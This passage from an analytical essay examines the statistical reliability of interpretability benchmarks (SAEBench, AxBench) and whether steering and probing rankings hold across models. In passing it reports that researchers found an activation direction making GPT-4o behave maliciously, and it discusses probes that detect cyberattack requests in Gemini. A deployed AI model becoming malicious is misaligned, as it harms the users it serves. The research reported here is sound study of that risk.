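RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin couldn't include them, but a separate experiment partly covers them. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents, so that each latent activated on the same inputs as before but wrote an unrelated direction. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, while automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and five-latent sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857. The last two metrics don't use the decoder, so a high score on them is no reason to expect a latent to steer well.

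### What remains of Matryoshka's five wins

Matryoshka led SAEBench on one-latent sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit leaves little reason to rely on the SCR and TPP results. SCR with few latents may still contain some information about quality, but it isn't reliable enough to support a ranking.

The sparse probing win was already the weakest. The minimum reliable difference for single evaluations is 0.035, and the training seed has a large effect, so a narrow lead on sparse probing is weak evidence that one design is better. Comparing seven designs also involves 21 pairs, so at the 95% level about one pair would look different by chance even if all seven were equally good.

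RAVEL is better because its scores are repeatable and rise during training. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with heavily restricted decoder directions can score as high on it as a fully trained one.

Chanin left absorption out because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. Chanin also helped implement the metric for SAEBench, so an audit by someone else would be useful. But noise is a poor explanation for the 0.44 gap between the absorption rates of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. The standard deviation would have to be at least 0.11 for that gap to fall within the minimum reliable difference, and the highest in Chanin's tables is 0.060. Matryoshka SAEs almost certainly have less absorption, though whether that matters for a given use is a separate question.

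### Sampling noise in AxBench

Chanin's audit doesn't cover AxBench, which has a different source of noise. Each steering score is an average over 500 concepts, with five scored answers per concept. A different set of concepts or instructions would have given a somewhat different average.

The 0-to-2 scale sets a limit on how different. If a method's average is $m$, the variance of its scores across concepts can't exceed $m(2-m)$, which it would reach only if every concept scored either 0 or 2. For two methods with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ over $n$ concepts each, sampling noise at the 95% level is therefore at most about

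$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{m_1(2-m_1) + m_2(2-m_2)}{n}}$$

This assumes that one method doesn't tend to do well on the concepts where the other does badly. The real noise is probably well below the limit, since most concepts don't score 0 or 2, and a hard concept tends to be hard for both methods. The table applies the formula to methods ranked next to each other in AxBench's four-layer averages, which cover 2,000 concepts.

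| Comparison | Gap | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting over LoReFT | 0.153 | 0.061 |
| LoReFT over LoRA | 0.126 | 0.059 |
| LoRA over ReFT-r1 | 0.072 | 0.056 |
| ReFT-r1 over DiffMean | 0.304 | 0.048 |
| DiffMean over SAE | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| SAE over SAE-A | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| SAE-A over LAT | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| LAT over PCA | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| PCA over linear probe | 0.007 | 0.027 |

From prompting down to the SAE, every gap between neighbouring methods is too large for sampling noise to explain. Below that, the order of neighbouring methods is uncertain, although the SAE's lead of 0.067 over the linear probe is large enough to rank the SAE higher.

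Two methods with different average scores can still tie at particular layers. Prompting and LoReFT tie on the 2B model, as do LoRA and ReFT-r1 at its layer 10. For DiffMean and the SAE, win rates are more informative than averages because they compare the two methods on the same concepts. DiffMean wins on 63.2% and 55.2% of concepts at the two layers of the 2B model, and on 64.3% and 52.2% at those of the 9B model. With 500 concepts, chance alone could move the win rate of two equally good methods about 4.4 percentage points from 50%. DiffMean is therefore ahead at three layers, but its lead at layer 31 of the 9B model is small enough to be due to chance.

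Full finetuning (SFT) is missing from the table because Wu and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts per layer to save computation. Its average of 0.676 places it between LoReFT and LoRA, but that placement is very uncertain because the noise limit for its comparison with LoRA is about 0.3.

At layer 20 of the 9B model, two newer methods score above AxBench's prompting result, HyperSteer by 0.016 and A-PSR by 0.045. Both leads are below the limit of about 0.12 for 500 concepts with scores this high. Either lead may be real, but showing that would require comparing the methods concept by concept.

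For detection, Wu and colleagues did make that comparison, with a paired t-test. It takes the difference $d$ between two methods' scores on each concept and calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. Differences in difficulty between concepts largely cancel out, so the test can detect smaller gaps. It still found no significant difference between DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1, which means that the top three places on the detection leaderboard are effectively a tie. The plain SAE trails even the word-counting classifier by 0.219, about nine times the noise limit.

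The detection order stayed much the same when Wu and colleagues ran the test with rare positives and scored it by F1. SAEs still did poorly, so any advantage a sparse latent might have from rarely firing by mistake didn't appear.

### Mistakes by the AxBench judge

Testing more concepts would reduce sampling noise but wouldn't correct a judge's consistent errors. Several of the wrong concept ratings of 0 in *Steering LLMs?* seem to be errors of this kind. With a latent labelled "training", for instance, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth. With one labelled "cavalry", it turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. Both outputs fit the latents' subjects, but the judge had only a one-word label, which may explain why it missed the connection.

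Jørgensen and Hansen noticed these cases while reading through their results, so the examples don't give an error rate. They suggest showing the judge some rated examples first, since AxBench gives it only written instructions. Their trial with students was too small to rule out a bias towards particular methods.

To see how large such a bias would need to be, suppose the judge wrongly gave 0 to a share $e$ of the SAE answers that deserved a positive score, and made no such mistakes with other methods. The SAE's true average would then be $0.165/(1-e)$. For the SAE to match DiffMean, $e$ would have to be 31%. Matching ReFT-r1 would require 70%, and matching prompting 82%. An error rate of 31% for SAEs alone seems unlikely but not absurd, given how short and vague some labels are. The higher rates are very hard to believe, especially as many of the SAE's failures are also irrelevant or incoherent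 answers, which would score 0 under any judge.

The judge and scoring procedure matter more when comparing scores from different papers. Arad and colleagues used a different judge from AxBench and a more generous averaging formula. Their unfiltered SAE score at layer 31 of the 9B model exceeded AxBench's by more than three times AxBench's average gap between DiffMean and the SAE. A new method's score is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers rerun the baselines with the same judge and formula.

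## Whether the rankings hold across layers, model sizes and model families

Most results in AxBench and SAEBench come from a few layers of two Gemma 2 models. AxBench's ranking of steering methods barely changes across its four Gemma 2 settings, but the order of its best detectors changes, as do the sizes of many gaps between methods. There is less evidence from outside Gemma 2. SAE steering also scores low on a Qwen model, and prompting still beats it on a Llama model, but part of Matryoshka's lead over other SAE designs disappears on Pythia-160M.

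### What it means for a ranking to hold

AxBench's tables show that broad kinds of method can keep their order, with prompting above SAEs for example, even when close rivals such as the linear probe and DiffMean change rank and the gaps between methods change size.

Take layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, which differ in both size and depth. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

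$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of places that method $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of methods. Eleven steering methods have scores in both settings. Prompting swaps places with LoReFT, the SAE swaps places with SAE-A, and the other seven methods keep their places. This makes $\sum d_i^2$ equal to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/1,320, or 0.98.

The five worst of the twelve detectors (LAT, the plain SAE, PCA and two gradient-based methods) keep the same order, but the order of the other seven changes.

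| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 (1st) | 0.869 (6th) |
| DiffMean | 0.948 (2nd) | 0.921 (3rd) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (3rd) | 0.942 (2nd) |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 (4th) | 0.854 (7th) |
| SAE-A | 0.924 (5th) | 0.907 (5th) |
| Prompting | 0.910 (6th) | 0.943 (1st) |
| Bag-of-words | 0.909 (7th) | 0.912 (4th) |

The squared changes in rank add up to 70. Over all twelve detectors, the rank correlation is 1 − 420/1,716, or 0.76, which looks like good agreement. Over the top seven alone, it is 1 − 420/336, or −0.25. The bottom five detectors keep the same ranks, so including them raises the correlation by about 1 without changing the total disagreement.

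A high correlation over a long list is therefore weak evidence that the order holds among the top methods, which are the ones people want to choose between. The correlation of −0.25 means that the order at one setting did not predict the order at the other. It isn't evidence of a reversal, because seven methods are too few to distinguish it from zero.

The same calculation for every pair of AxBench's settings gives these correlations:

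| Settings | Steering, 11 methods | Detection, 12 methods | Detection, top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B layer 10, 2B layer 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 9B layer 20, 9B layer 31 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 2B layer 10, 9B layer 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2B layer 20, 9B layer 20 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 2B layer 10, 9B layer 31 | 0.98 | 0.76 | −0.25 |
| 2B layer 20, 9B layer 31 | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.49 |

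The order of the steering methods is stable across all settings. The order of the top detectors at layer 31 of the 9B model differs most from the others. Relative depth doesn't explain this, since layer 20 of the 2B model is at a similar relative depth (81%, compared with 76% for layer 31 of the 9B model), and those two settings agree least.

Much of the disagreement comes from ReFT-r1, which scores 0.966 at layer 20 of the 9B model but 0.869 at layer 31. Model size can't explain this drop because both layers are in the same model.

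Some of the other changes may have nothing to do with Gemma 2's activations, because each setting has its own 500 concepts and its own texts. Bag-of-words and prompting, which asks GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present, help gauge this effect because neither reads the activations. Their scores still vary between settings, by 0.027 for bag-of-words and 0.033 for prompting. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the seven leading detectors are all within 0.043 of one another, so a new list of concepts could reorder several of them by itself. It is unlikely to explain ReFT-r1's fall of 0.097.

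### Effects of model size and of layer

The steering order is stable, but the gaps between methods change considerably. DiffMean leads the SAE by 0.120 at layer 10 of the 2B model and by only 0.018 at layer 31 of the 9B model. Between the same two settings, prompting's lead over the SAE grows from 0.521 to 0.932.

Averaging AxBench's steering scores in two ways helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the layer. The "earlier" columns average layer 10 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B model, and the "later" columns average layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 31 of the 9B model.

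| Method | 2B | 9B | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.887 | 0.902 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.611 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| DiffMean | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.310 | 0.168 |
| SAE | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.146 |

Prompting's score rises by half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the scores of the SAE and DiffMean barely change. This is probably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps a prompt much more than it helps an added vector. An easier list of concepts for the larger model wouldn't explain the pattern, because it should help every method.

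The choice of layer, by contrast, makes little difference to prompting and finetuning, but at the later layers DiffMean loses almost half its score, ReFT-r1 loses 28% and the SAE loses 21%. The layer is therefore the main concern when comparing two single-direction methods, and the model is a concern when comparing either of them with prompting.

The best steering factor can also depend on the layer. Wu and colleagues found that a larger factor always made answers less relevant to the request. As the factor rose, the concept became stronger and then weaker at the earlier layers, but mostly kept getting stronger at the later ones. A factor tuned at one layer could therefore make a method perform worse at another.

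In concept detection, the gap between the plain SAE and DiffMean is larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model. The SAE's average falls from 0.745 on the 2B model to 0.645 on the 9B model, while DiffMean stays close to 0.94. The cause may be SAE width rather than model size. AxBench took its concepts for the 2B model from SAEs with about 16,000 latents, and those for the 9B model from SAEs with about 131,000. Wider SAEs tend to split a concept into narrower latents, so the latent behind each label may miss more of the texts that fit the label.

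SAE-A's results support this explanation. SAE-A picks its latents using labelled texts, and its average is nearly the same on both models (0.918 and 0.916). The larger model's SAEs evidently contain latents that detect the concepts about as well as the smaller model's do, but choosing latents by their own labels selects worse ones. Testing a 16,000-latent SAE on the 9B model would show whether the width is responsible.

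Closely matched methods also swap ranks among the newer steering methods. RePS, which trains on preferred and rejected responses, beats prompting by 0.058 at layer 10 of the 2B model when it uses a single vector. But it trails prompting by 0.125 at layer 20 of the same model, and by 0.183 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The layer 10 result alone would support the claim that RePS beats prompting. RePS was also tested on Gemma 3, which extends the comparison to a newer generation of models but not to another developer's.

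### Gemma Scope's SAEs at two sizes

SAEBench offers a cleaner comparison of model sizes. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Those layers are about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through each model, and one team trained all the SAEs with the same design, so relative depth and SAE design are nearly constant across the two models.

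Width had the same effects in the 9B model as in the smaller one. Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Sparse probing scores rose at later layers in both models.

Gemma Scope can't show whether the ranking of SAE designs holds across layers and model sizes, because its SAEs all use JumpReLU. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs, but at only one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The order was similar for SAEs with 4,000 and 16,000 latents, though the differences were clearer at 65,000. Matryoshka's lead therefore has some support across SAE widths, but the benchmark didn't test it at another Gemma 2 layer or on the 9B model.

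Unlearning scores were near zero at layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, whatever the width of the SAE. Comparing SAE designs at those layers would produce a tie or a ranking determined by noise, even if one design were clearly better at removing knowledge elsewhere.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a related problem with the original absorption metric, which measured how removing a latent affected the model's spelling. Partway through the network, the model copies information about a word's first letter from that word to the final token of the text, and after that, removing a latent at the original word has no effect. The team replaced this part of the metric so that it would work at every layer. Something similar could explain the unlearning result. By three-quarters of the way through the network, the model may have already moved information about a biology question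 away from the question's words, so suppressing latents on those words would come too late.

### Moving concept directions between the two models

Rankings of methods are more likely to transfer between two models if the models represent concepts in similar ways. Wu and colleagues tested this for ReFT-r1 with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They trained ReFT-r1 on both Gemma 2 models with the same concepts, so each concept $c$ had a direction in each model. They then fitted a matrix $A$ and a constant $b$ so that

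$$w_c^{\text{9B}} \approx A\, w_c^{\text{2B}} + b$$

The researchers fitted one map from the 2B model's concept directions to the 9B model's, and another in reverse. They fitted both on about 16,000 concepts, leaving out the 500 that AxBench uses for testing. To get a test concept's direction in the 9B model, they applied the first map to its direction in the 2B model, without training ReFT-r1 on that concept in the 9B model.

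| Layer 20 | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, direction trained there | 0.965 | 0.509 |
| 2B, direction mapped from 9B | 0.954 | 0.444 |
| 9B, direction trained there | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| 9B, direction mapped from 2B | 0.974 | 0.541 |

The mapped directions detect concepts about as well as the originals and keep around 86% of the originals' steering score. They steer far better than DiffMean or the SAE at the same layers, so ReFT-r1 still ranks above both after the transfer. In Wu and colleagues' main results, LoRA scores 0.641 and 0.602 at these layers and LoReFT scores higher, which contradicts their claim that the mapped directions outperform finetuning.

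Although the matrix has about 8.3 million entries, each output coordinate depends on only 2,304 of them when the map goes from the smaller model to the larger one, and there were several times that many training concepts. The test also used new concepts. The map must therefore capture a relationship between the two models that holds for concepts in general, rather than just fitting the training concepts.

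The steering result is better evidence for that relationship than the detection result. Word counting alone scores above 0.90 on AxBench's texts, so a mapped direction could detect well by carrying over a few characteristic words. Steering is a harder test because the direction has to make the other model write about the concept.

Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B to produce a ReFT-r1 direction from a concept's written description. These directions scored 0.415 for steering on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model, slightly below the directions mapped from the other model. A mapped direction may therefore carry more information than the description does, but with 500 concepts, neither difference is large enough to be certain.

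Gemma 2 may be an unusually favourable case. Google DeepMind trained both models by distillation, which could make their representations more alike than those of two models from different developers. The experiment used only supervised directions, so it doesn't show that an SAE latent in one model has a counterpart in the other.

### Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M is the only model besides Gemma-2-2B on which SAEBench compares all seven designs. The designs ranked in much the same order on reconstruction as they did on Gemma-2-2B. But the results on the four metrics that depend on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption) were very different, and Matryoshka no longer had an advantage on SCR.

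Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the smaller model, Pythia, which may not represent the labelled concepts robustly. If so, Matryoshka has no advantage at separating gender from profession because Pythia represents them too poorly for any SAE to separate.

This is plausible because measurement errors change the SCR score more when there is little room for improvement. Suppose the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma and a good one has 0.95. An error of 0.01 in measuring the improvement then changes the score by 0.03. If the two accuracies on a weaker model were 0.70 and 0.76, the same error would change the score by 0.17, which could easily hide a difference between designs.

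But this explanation is a guess that nobody has tested separately, and the two setups also differ in other ways. Pythia-160M represents each token with 768 numbers, a third as many as Gemma-2-2B, so an SAE with 65,000 latents has about 85 latents per dimension on Pythia and 28 on Gemma. Layer 8 of Pythia-160M is also three-quarters of the way through the network, whereas layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is halfway. Either difference could affect how much an SAE gains from nesting. Comparing the designs on larger Pythia models, at matching depths and with the same number of latents per dimension, would help isolate the effect of a model's ability.

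The SCR result also matters less because Chanin doubts the metric. Testing whether Matryoshka leads on absorption in another capable model would be more useful than explaining why it has no SCR advantage on a weak one.

### SAE steering on Qwen

In most comparisons between model families, the SAEs come from different teams and have different labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* avoids this by training its own 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. Each set of 30 covers five designs at six levels of sparsity. All the SAEs have about 16,000 latents, sit in the middle of their model and were trained on about 500 million tokens from the same text collection.

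The researchers scored each SAE with SAEBench's automated interpretability test and AxBench's steering test. For steering, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE, used the automatic labels as concepts and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also tried two ways of selecting the latents likely to steer well. One was the output score of Arad and colleagues. The other was their own measure, which strengthens a latent and records how much this changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, this is

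$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If strengthening a latent raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about −1.4. Latents with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, no selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
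| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| Interpretability and steering, $\tau_b$ | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Without selection, the SAEs steer about as badly on Qwen as on Gemma. The Qwen score of 0.171 is higher than the two Gemma scores by slightly more than sampling noise would explain, and it is almost the same as AxBench's SAE average of 0.165. The low SAE score therefore isn't specific to Gemma 2 or Gemma Scope. Model size made little difference within Gemma 2, as in AxBench.

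The experiment left out prompting, DiffMean and ReFT-r1, so it doesn't test whether AxBench's ranking holds on Qwen. It shows only that the SAE's score is similar there.

The selection rules ranked in the same order on all three models, but the size of the gap varied. Selecting by confidence beat selecting by output score by 41% on Gemma-2-2B, 37% on Qwen and 13% on Gemma-2-9B. These figures average 30%, well below the 52.52% the paper reports, perhaps because the paper averages percentages for individual SAEs.

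The selection of latents also favoured the winner. The researchers tried several subsets of latents for the confidence measure and kept whichever steered best for each SAE, and the smallest subset contained only a few latents. This selection favours a high score on every model, so agreement between the three models doesn't remove the bias.

The last row of the table answers the question in the paper's title. Kendall's $\tau_b$ compares SAEs two at a time. Without ties, it is

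$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and $D$ is the number in which it steers worse. A value of 0.46 means that the two measures agree on 73% of pairs, and 0.22 means that they agree on 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

More interpretable SAEs thus tended to steer better on every model, though only slightly. The link looks twice as strong on Qwen as on Gemma-2-2B, but 30 SAEs per model aren't enough to establish that difference. If there is no real link, each value has a standard error of about 0.13, so the gap of 0.24 is about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. The link on Gemma-2-2B alone could be due to chance.

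Noise in the steering scores probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Each SAE is scored on its own set of 100 concepts, with five answers per concept, so two equally good SAEs could easily get different scores because one was, by chance, tested on easier concepts.

Sparsity seemed to matter more than model family. Across the three models, $\tau_b$ was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, 0.18 with 320, and −0.22 with 520. Only the 0.54 was clearly different from zero. A study that compared Gemma with Qwen at different sparsities could therefore mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of the model.

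The paper also claims that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the latents that steer best. The correlation there was −0.07 overall and close to zero on each model. But the paper compared interpretability with the percentage gain in steering score from selecting latents, not with the score after selection. An SAE that starts with a low score can more easily gain a large percentage. Since less interpretable SAEs tended to start lower, this would push the correlation down even if more interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection.

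The SAEBench scores of these SAEs show that the model doesn't explain every difference between studies. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption fell as L0 rose. The newer paper describes the opposite trend, with absorption low when few latents are active and rising with L0. The trend is most noticeable on Qwen, but the paper also describes it on Gemma-2-2B, at the same layer that SAEBench used. The conflict on Gemma-2-2B must therefore come from the SAEs, the evaluation or the reading of the plots.

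The five designs did not include Matryoshka. Training Matryoshka SAEs in the same way would have tested whether their lead on absorption holds in a second model family.

### Adding and clamping on Llama

On AxBench, adding a latent's direction steered better than clamping the latent, but this ranking looks fragile even within Gemma 2. At layer 31 of the 9B model, clamping had a 49% win rate against adding, so the two were nearly tied.

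On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a trial with one latent for the Eiffel Tower produced the opposite order. Clamping made the model mention the tower more often than adding did, without making its answers less fluent or less relevant. Prompting still worked far better. An instruction to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.67 on AxBench's scale, compared with 0.44 for adding the latent.

The model is only one possible reason for the reversal, because the trial also used a different SAE, a different judge and answers of up to 512 tokens instead of 128. It tested one concept, using a latent that a person had checked against the texts that activate it, whereas AxBench relied on labels alone for its 500 latents. The trial tested its latent on 400 requests, which gives a good deal of evidence about how steering varies between requests, but with only one concept there is almost no evidence about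 variation between concepts.

Adding and clamping are also so similar mathematically that which one ranks higher can easily depend on how a team implements them. Prompting's lead is too large to depend on such details, and it appears on both model families.

### Separating the model from everything else

The table lists the comparisons between models and what else changed in each. Two rows repeat Llama results discussed earlier, from the study of 113 probing datasets and from the search for latents that match forum tags.

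| Models | Comparison | Did the order hold? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | AxBench's steering methods | Yes, except for close pairs | Layers, concepts, SAE width |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | AxBench's top seven detectors | Only partly | Layers, concepts |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Widths of Gemma Scope SAEs | Yes | Latents per dimension |
| Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | Seven SAE designs | On reconstruction, but not on SCR | Size, depth, latents per dimension |
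| Gemma 2 and Qwen-2.5-3B | Three ways to choose latents | Yes, with different gaps | Very little |
| Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting and one SAE latent | Yes | SAE, concept, judge, answer length |
| Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B | Adding and clamping | No | SAE, concept, judge, answer length |
| Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary probes and SAE probes | Yes | SAE |
| Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | Steering with latents matched to forum tags | No, it worked poorly on Llama | SAE |

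A ranking that holds is easier to interpret than one that changes. If prompting beats an SAE on Llama even though the SAE, the judge and the concept are all different, the result probably doesn't depend on any of them. When the ranking changes, as it does for adding and clamping, any of the differences could be responsible.

Some rows are also stronger tests than others. Prompting leads SAE steering by so much on Gemma 2 that only a drastic change would reverse the order, so finding the same order on Llama is reassuring but not surprising. The order is most likely to change between methods with similar scores, such as DiffMean and the probe for detection or two SAE designs for absorption, but hardly any tests compare these outside Gemma 2.

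AxBench could be rerun on another model family without new SAEs. Its concepts are written descriptions, so researchers could use the same 500 to train DiffMean, probes and ReFT-r1 on Qwen or Llama and compare them with prompting. The positive texts could stay the same, but the new model would need to generate the negative texts, since AxBench uses the steered model's ordinary answers for these. This would test most of the ranking with the same concepts and judge.

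Adding SAEs takes more compute, but an academic group could do it. The 30 SAEs for Qwen took about 37 hours to train on two GPUs, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. Evaluating the steering of each one took another 16 hours and about $5 in judge fees. A rerun of AxBench doesn't need six sparsity levels and five designs, so it could use a single well-trained SAE per layer, which would take much less compute.

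For Gemma 3, researchers can use the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 instead of training their own. But the model, the SAEs and the SAEs' labels are all new, so a better SAE score than on Gemma 2 could come from any of them. Running DiffMean and ReFT-r1, which don't use SAEs, on both models with the same list of concepts would show how much the change of model affected the scores. Choosing latents with labelled texts, as SAE-A does, would then help separate the effect of better SAEs from that of better labels.

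## Whether the rankings say anything about frontier models

The largest model in either benchmark has 9 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable systems that companies offer, are almost certainly much larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. Published work on large models fits two of AxBench's broad results, that prompting is hard to beat and that a good supervised probe detects things about as well as a prompted model. Less evidence exists for SAEs. The best comparison on equal terms uses an open model with 70 billion parameters and a different task.

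Anyone who applies the Gemma 2 rankings to a frontier model is assuming that:

1. the larger model also represents concepts as directions in its activations;
2. its SAEs are no better, relative to simpler methods, than Gemma 2's;
3. prompting is at least as strong there;
4. the benchmarks' tasks resemble what people need from such a model.

### Directions in larger models

DiffMean, linear probes and SAEs all depend on the first assumption, but prompting doesn't. If the assumption didn't hold, prompting's lead would probably grow, and the order of the other methods could change completely.

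There is good evidence that production models represent some concepts as directions in their activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs, the widest with about 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, found a direction in GPT-4o that made the model malicious when added to its activations. Subtracting the direction from models that had become malicious made them behave better.

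These results show that some concepts, though not necessarily all, have such directions. The Claude SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token. Nobody knows how much of the remaining variance, up to 35%, consists of further directions.

### Whether a bigger SAE would do better

An SAE with 34 million latents could have a better match for each concept than AxBench's SAEs, which have at most about 131,000. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

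They then looked at how often a concept has to appear in text before an SAE learns a latent for it, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The frequency at which an SAE was more likely than not to have the latent was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that ever fire in practice. The widest SAE had about 12 million of these, so it would usually have a latent for something mentioned once in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents. DiffMean needs a few dozen examples, however rare the concept is.

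This problem doesn't show up in AxBench because the benchmark takes its concepts from the labels of existing latents. Users of a frontier model would choose their own concepts, and the SAE would have no single latent for some of them. It might still represent such a concept with a combination of latents, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, but the user would have to find that combination.

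Larger SAEs also split concepts more finely. A single latent for San Francisco in the million-latent SAE became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Using wider SAEs could therefore worsen the drop in detection already seen with the wider SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

Labels were an unreliable guide to steering on Claude too. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Strengthening a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while one about immigrants taking jobs changed it by 3.9 points. Arad and colleagues found the same mismatch on Gemma 2 between what activates a latent and the effect of steering with it. At least one cause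 of the SAEs' low steering scores is therefore present in a production model.

None of this compares an SAE with DiffMean on Claude, so the second assumption remains plausible but untested there.

### Whether prompting keeps its lead

AxBench (Wu et al.) reports that prompting's average steering score rose by 0.36 from the 2B model to the 9B model, reaching 1.07, while the SAE's score barely changed. The gap may keep growing with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish that.

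But two model sizes are too few to tell whether scores rise steadily or jump once and then level off. The 9B model has about three and a half times as many parameters as the 2B model. If each further increase by that factor added another 0.36, prompting would exceed the maximum score of 2 at a little over 200 billion parameters. The scores must therefore level off at some point, but these two results don't show where.

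Anthropic's researchers ran a small comparison of prompting and steering on Claude 3 Sonnet, reported in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024). They wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each giving the model a different opinion. Depending on the prompt, the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%. Steering with an anti-abortion latent raised that share by about 50 percentage points, and steering with a latent for left-wing politics lowered it by 47.

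Both methods had side effects. With the immigration prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 29.6% to 51.9%. Prompting wasn't entirely predictable either, since the prompt that strongly opposed abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than the milder one (83%). Durmus and colleagues concluded that neither method was clearly better.

This result is much closer than AxBench's, but the test was also easier for steering. A multiple-choice answer doesn't have to be fluent or stay on topic, and steered models lose many of their AxBench points on those two requirements. The researchers had also picked latents that suited the questions. Prompting still had the wider range, so the comparison gives no reason to expect SAEs to overtake prompting on larger models. Ten prompts on one model are too few to show how large prompting's lead is.

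### What developers use probes for

Detecting misuse is more useful to developers than making a model mention a chosen topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in every answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

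The probes were compared with Gemini models prompted to classify each request. The weighted error in the table penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The other two columns cover long inputs, which run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
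| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention probe | 2.50% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |

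Kramár and colleagues write that the rolling attention probe outperforms all the language models, but their results put it behind Flash and Pro. The order depends partly on the weight given to missed attacks. The reported errors match a weight of 2 for each type of missed attack, while the paper's formula gives 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the probe and 4.1% for Pro. The margins of error are wide in any case, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes and the prompted models perform similarly, as they did on AxBench.

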